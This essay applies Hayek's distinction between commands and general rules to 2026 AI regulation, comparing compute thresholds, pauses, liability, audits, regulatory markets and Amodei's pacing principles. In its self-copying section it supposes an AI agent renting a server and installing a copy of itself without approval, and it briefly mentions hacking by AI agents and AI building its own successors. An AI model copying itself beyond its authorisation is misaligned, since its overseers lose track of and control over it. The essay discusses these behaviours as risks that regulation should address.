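Hayek's *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981), an essay from the 1960s that Liberty Fund later reprinted, distinguishes commands from general rules. A command directs a particular person to do a particular thing, which suits an organization where someone has chosen the goal and given everyone a position. A general rule applies to everybody in the same situation and leaves other decisions to them. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* quotes his condition that such a rule covers "an unknown and indeterminable number of persons and instances".

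Hayek compared making rules to growing a crystal. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms, but she can't build one by placing each molecule, and she doesn't control where any molecule ends up. A legislature that relies on general rules likewise influences the character of an economy but gives up control of the details.

To judge whether to order one company to delay a model by two months, officials need to know what the model can do, who is waiting for it, and what those people will use in the meantime. If lawmakers instead require every developer to test whether its models can help someone make viruses, they need to know that such models can be dangerous, that the test catches most of the dangerous ones, and that the harm prevented outweighs the burden of testing. They may be wrong about all this, but they don't need to find out what particular people are working on.

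Hayek accepted that following a rule can mean ignoring facts one knows. He argued that if a kind of action usually does more harm than good, nobody should make an exception just because the few consequences they can foresee in one case all look favourable. By that reasoning, a regulator shouldn't waive the virus test for a developer with a good reputation.

Hayek also thought that some rules must be enforced because each person would gain by breaking them, even though everyone depends on others following them. AI companies may be in this position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the industry's leaders increasingly expected to need a slowdown, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. So even if companies haven't adopted a limit voluntarily, they might still be better off under one.

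He did argue that a government should not let an economy organize itself under general rules and then issue commands to individual participants, because only they know the circumstances they are responding to. The American government came close to doing this in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Officials can learn a good deal from tests about what such models can do, but not which customers had come to rely on Fable 5. If the government had published the test and the passing score beforehand, the companies could at least have predicted the decision.

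A general rule can be stricter than a specific order. For example, a worldwide ban on training large models would restrict people far more than an order delaying one model.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | What the authority must know | How fast that knowledge ages | How a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Which methods will work and what people will want | Within months | Hardly at all, since nobody sees what the rejected projects would have found |
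| Licensing each model | What the model can do, and perhaps what it is worth | With every update | An accident after a wrong approval, but little after a wrong refusal |
| Compute threshold | Roughly how much computing a dangerous ability takes | Within a year or two | Dangerous models below the line, harmless ones above it |
| Pause | Who is training, what the delay will achieve and when to end it | As research and rivals advance | Secret training, or deaths that a delayed invention would have prevented |
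| Limit on self-copying | What counts as a copy and whether a person approved it | Slowly | Complaints about a bad definition, or copies that nobody can account for |
| Liability with insurance | Who caused a harm and what it cost | Slowly for courts, faster for insurers | Unpaid victims, or useful products that nobody will insure |
| Independent audits | Which auditors are competent and independent | As models and methods change | An accident at a company that passed |

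Hayek's argument applies fully to a ministry that chooses research directions. In 2010 few experts in computer vision expected neural networks to dominate the field, and two years later a neural network won the field's main competition by a wide margin. A ministry that followed expert opinion would have backed other methods.

A licence can require a judgement of danger, of value, or of both. A laboratory can often test for danger, but value depends on thousands of uses that the regulator has never heard of. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. The Decoder reports that the tests would cover computer attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that an agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. Such a licence would require a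 judgement of danger only. Amodei compares the testing to aircraft inspection, which somewhat overstates what AI regulators can know. Aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations, and an aircraft type stays much the same for years.

Officials need little local knowledge to impose a pause, because they don't have to compare projects. But they have to know what people will do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Officials also have to know when to end the pause. According to AI Safety Newsletter, an open letter with more than 50,000 signatories called for a moratorium on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety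 and strong public support. Somebody would have to decide whether scientists agreed. A fixed end date avoids this, but it may arrive before the research has succeeded.

The difficult part of limiting self-copying is defining it. Suppose an online shop's software automatically starts 500 extra copies of its customer-service agent every morning and shuts them down at night. The law should probably allow this, because a person chose the setting, but it should not allow the agent itself to rent a server and install a copy there. To draw this line, an authority needs to know how companies run software, but not what any agent is for. The way companies run software changes more slowly than what the software can do.

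Liability leaves most of the knowledge with the companies. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on precautions that reduce the chance of a $500 million accident from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, the precautions reduce its expected damages by $3 million, so it buys them. No official has to know that the precautions exist. This fits Hayek's view that people should bear the consequences of how they use their resources.

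The reasoning fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. If the accident would cost $100 billion and the company is worth $1 billion, the same precautions would save other people hundreds of millions of dollars but the company only $6 million, so it would refuse to pay $10 million for them. Compulsory insurance helps up to the amount an insurer can cover, and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company. But insurers can only guess at the right premium for a danger that has never occurred.

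How much a court must know also depends on the legal standard. Strict liability applies however careful the company was, so the court must establish only what caused the harm and what it cost. Amodei prefers a standard of reasonable care, which is fairer to careful companies but requires the court to also work out which precautions were reasonable at the time.

Auditors face the problem Gogoll describes, that nobody at a company may have all the knowledge needed to recognize a harm. In one of his examples, a data engineer working on an insurer's pricing program adds a step that converts addresses into map locations. The risk scores then reflect the demographic makeup of each neighbourhood, but the engineer regards the step as routine. An auditor who reads only the fairness policy will miss this effect. Even if the engineer raises a concern, managers may discount it because ethics isn't part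 of the engineer's job. Gogoll argues that a review board or a reporting channel can't solve this problem alone.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Many proposals apply only to models whose training takes more than a certain amount of computing. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Companies can estimate how many operations a model will take before training starts. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁶ in about 96 days.

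The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor *r* each year, then

Computing needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ

Suppose a dangerous ability takes exactly 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows what happens at two rates and how long a company with 1,000 of those chips would need.

| Years from now | Needed if it falls threefold a year | Time on 1,000 chips | Needed if it falls sixfold a year | Time on 1,000 chips |
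|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 322 days | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107 days | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days |

Neither rate is far-fetched. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling roughly fourfold a year. (Cost can also fall because chips get cheaper, so it isn't quite the same measure.)

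This is a large concession to the Hayekians, because the right threshold depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. After three years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of eight. Lowering the threshold to keep up with those discoveries would bring in ever smaller companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. An authority that only wants to watch the leading developers would have to raise the threshold instead. If those developers use four times as much computing each year, their largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations in three years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ then covers many ordinary models.

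A fixed threshold is still useful because the first company to reach a new ability will usually need a lot of computing, so the law will probably cover it. In the slower case, a company with 1,000 chips needs three years of other people's progress before it can do the same within a few months. Governments and businesses can use those years to learn what the ability does and prepare for it.

### Revising rules without ruling by decree

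According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June 2026 framework starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a test of revenue or spending. The company wants a yearly review and a later switch to thresholds based on what models can do, since the computing needed keeps falling. A threshold of ability doesn't go out of date when training takes less computing, but nobody can apply it until the model exists and someone has tested it. It therefore makes sense to use a computing threshold to determine who must test, and the test results to determine what happens next. If the computing threshold is wrong, some companies pay for a needless test, which does much less harm than a needless ban.

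Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that safety rules should develop like software, through a rough early version and frequent revisions. Waiting for mature research on the risks could take decades, and detailed rules written now could be badly wrong. He suggests that critics worry less about gaps in the early versions and instead check how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. This applies trial and error to the rules themselves. Hayek also expected law to improve through piecemeal experiment, though slowly.

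Frequent revision also causes problems, because developers can't plan around a rule that changes every month. If officials can rewrite the rule after seeing a company's plans, it hardly differs from a command. A legislature can limit these problems by having an agency revise the number on a fixed date, announce the change some months ahead and apply it to every developer.

### Regulatory markets

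Some designs rely on competition to discover safety methods. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets since 2019. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators. Each AI company must hire one of them but can choose which. The regulators compete to develop cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcome, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients do too much harm.

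The government then needs to know what counts as harm and how to measure it, but not how to prevent it. This is close to Hayek's own division of labour, in which officials set the terms and competitors find the methods.

The weak point is that the AI company, rather than the people it might harm, pays the regulator. Suppose one regulator charges $3 million, takes six weeks and finds 90 percent of dangerous faults, while another charges $1 million, takes a week and finds half. A company in a hurry will choose the second unless the government can tell which one finds more faults.

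The government can judge regulators by their results when the harms are common. If the clients of one regulator give 60 wrong drug doses per 100,000 answers and those of another give 30, the difference will show within months. For rare catastrophes, the comparison would take too long to be useful. Suppose each regulator oversees five companies, and a good one cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each company from one in 500 to one in 1,000. On average, the bad regulator's clients will cause one catastrophe a century and the good regulator's clients one every two centuries. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to buy.

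California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, adapts this idea. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. This gives developers a reason to seek certification without requiring it. But if the certifiers are lax, victims lose some of their legal recourse when they most need it. In contrast to the bill, Amodei argues in his November 2026 essay that compliance with safety laws should not shield a company from liability.

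### Polycentric governance

Hayek sometimes called a spontaneous order polycentric, meaning it has many centres of decision. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several overlapping bodies make rules. Sternberg (2025), in *Spontaneous Order*, recounts that economists used to expect people to ruin shared pastures and fisheries unless a government stopped them. Ostrom found communities around the world that had successfully managed such resources themselves.

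In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a centuries-old rule forbade people to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. Nobody had to calculate how much grass the mountain could supply. Neighbours could easily count cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the fine, which gave him a reason to check.

Sternberg concludes that such systems conserve resources better than state regulation does. That is too strong as a general claim, because Ostrom also described fisheries and irrigation schemes whose users failed to cooperate. Some of the successes she described depended on government help. For example, Californian water users relied on courts to settle their rights.

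The approach suits AI harms that stay local. A hospital association can write rules for AI in its wards, and teachers can do so for AI in exams. Both will notice failures, and other associations can copy what works. The villagers of Törbel were in a similar position, since they knew who was entitled to use the pasture and suffered themselves if it wore out. The approach fits poorly when a developer's model helps someone cause an epidemic on another continent, because the developer doesn't belong to a community of this kind with the people harmed.

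### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who debated Verdon on whether anyone can steer AI, calls his position d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, particularly those that work without a powerful central body. For example, better air filters protect people from a virus no matter who made the virus. Buterin's historical model is Switzerland, which was hard to invade but easy to trade with. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes him at length.

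Favouring defensive technologies avoids much of the need for bans, but someone has to judge which technologies favour defence. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Buterin admits that maximizing profit won't automatically lead in the right directions. Nielsen notes that Buterin doesn't really specify how markets should change, and suggests that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply. A funder could reduce the need for judgement by offering a prize for any filter that removes 99 percent of viruses and costs under $100. The funder would still have to know that cheap filters are worth having, but inventors would work out how to make them.

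Buterin also gives an example of the limits of decentralization. He advised a scheme in which small donors' contributions determined how a larger fund was divided among public projects. Donors had no way to signal that a project was harmful, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to harms than to reward benefits, which is why even democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. His conclusion weakens the case for trying to limit dangerous AI without an authority.

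### The proposals and laws of 2026

The least demanding proposal is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed it. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office reported more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now. In Hayek's terms, they want governments to be able to find out certain things, such as whether another country is keeping to an agreement. Gottheimer went further and called for mandatory rules.

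The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires the government to know almost nothing. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

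The accord is voluntary, although its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, with a report due in 120 days, around 1 February 2027.

State laws require an authority to know somewhat more. The Decoder groups Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Such laws make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state has to know whether a company has published a plan and followed it, but leaves the plan's contents largely to the company. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026) called recent hacking by AI agents a "warning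 shot".

Amodei's essays go furthest. In September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and that those countries then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. By pacing he means taking enough time to make models safe while training and technical progress continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

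The speed limit is the most interesting of the five to a Hayekian because it is a general rule. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier do research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If AI could one day build its successor in ten days, a company with no limit might go through 36 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would allow five, and a 90-day wait three. The rule works without anyone predicting how fast AI research will get, though it doesn't limit how large each step is. Officials would have to know whether a model advances the frontier and which work counts as safety research. A tool that finds errors in training data could serve both safety research and work that advances the frontier. Amodei would also let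 an agency extend the wait for a model, which turns the rule back into a command for that model.

As of 30 November these principles were an outline without the force of law. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and held back general releases of new frontier models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control of Congress, also in January.

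### Who writes the standards

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that pacing would mainly protect established companies such as Anthropic. An audit that costs $5 million a year is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 50 percent for one that earns $10 million. A revenue threshold can exempt small companies, as Anthropic's framework would, but it gives companies just below the threshold a reason not to grow.

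The magazine also argues that the evaluators Amodei favours appear to have ties to him and his company. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, says it takes no money from AI companies. But according to the magazine, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. None of this shows that the evaluators' findings are wrong, but an auditor who depends on a client has a reason to be lenient. A government could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. When economists including Esther Duflo tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

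In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the writer Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but sees no reason to let the industry police itself, least of all under the leading company's guidance. The knowledge problem makes self-policing hard to avoid, because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that built them. A regulator has to hire these people or trust what the companies report.

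Weak standards may be as likely as strict ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks a determined company could probably game any risk report that a law specified. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He also reports that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators quite the same access as employees, in order to protect trade secrets.

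Amodei now argues that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard to block a model. A single weak federal standard would also end the comparison between states that polycentric governance relies on.

A strong standard gives somebody power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold its kill switch. This complaint applies most strongly to an agency that can block any model it considers an unacceptable risk, because so much depends on the agency's judgement. It applies less to a fixed waiting period or a copying limit, because a court can check whether the officials kept to the rule.

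### Rules that stop at the border

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation by the full 90 days and China didn't wait, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. The real loss would be smaller, because people could keep working during the wait.

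Governments trying to verify a pause agreement face a different kind of ignorance from the one Hayek described. He was concerned with knowledge that people aren't hiding but haven't been asked for, like what a hospital's night staff know about discharge notes. A government that breaks a pause will conceal its data centres. Prices and local initiative won't reveal them, so the other side needs inspectors, satellite pictures or records of chip sales.

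The instruments differ in how much they depend on foreign cooperation. A country can hold a company liable for harm to the country's residents, at least if the company has assets there. It can also require an audit of any model that a company sells to them, wherever the company trained it. But it can't enforce a copying limit on an agent that rents servers abroad unless the other country lets inspectors see the records.
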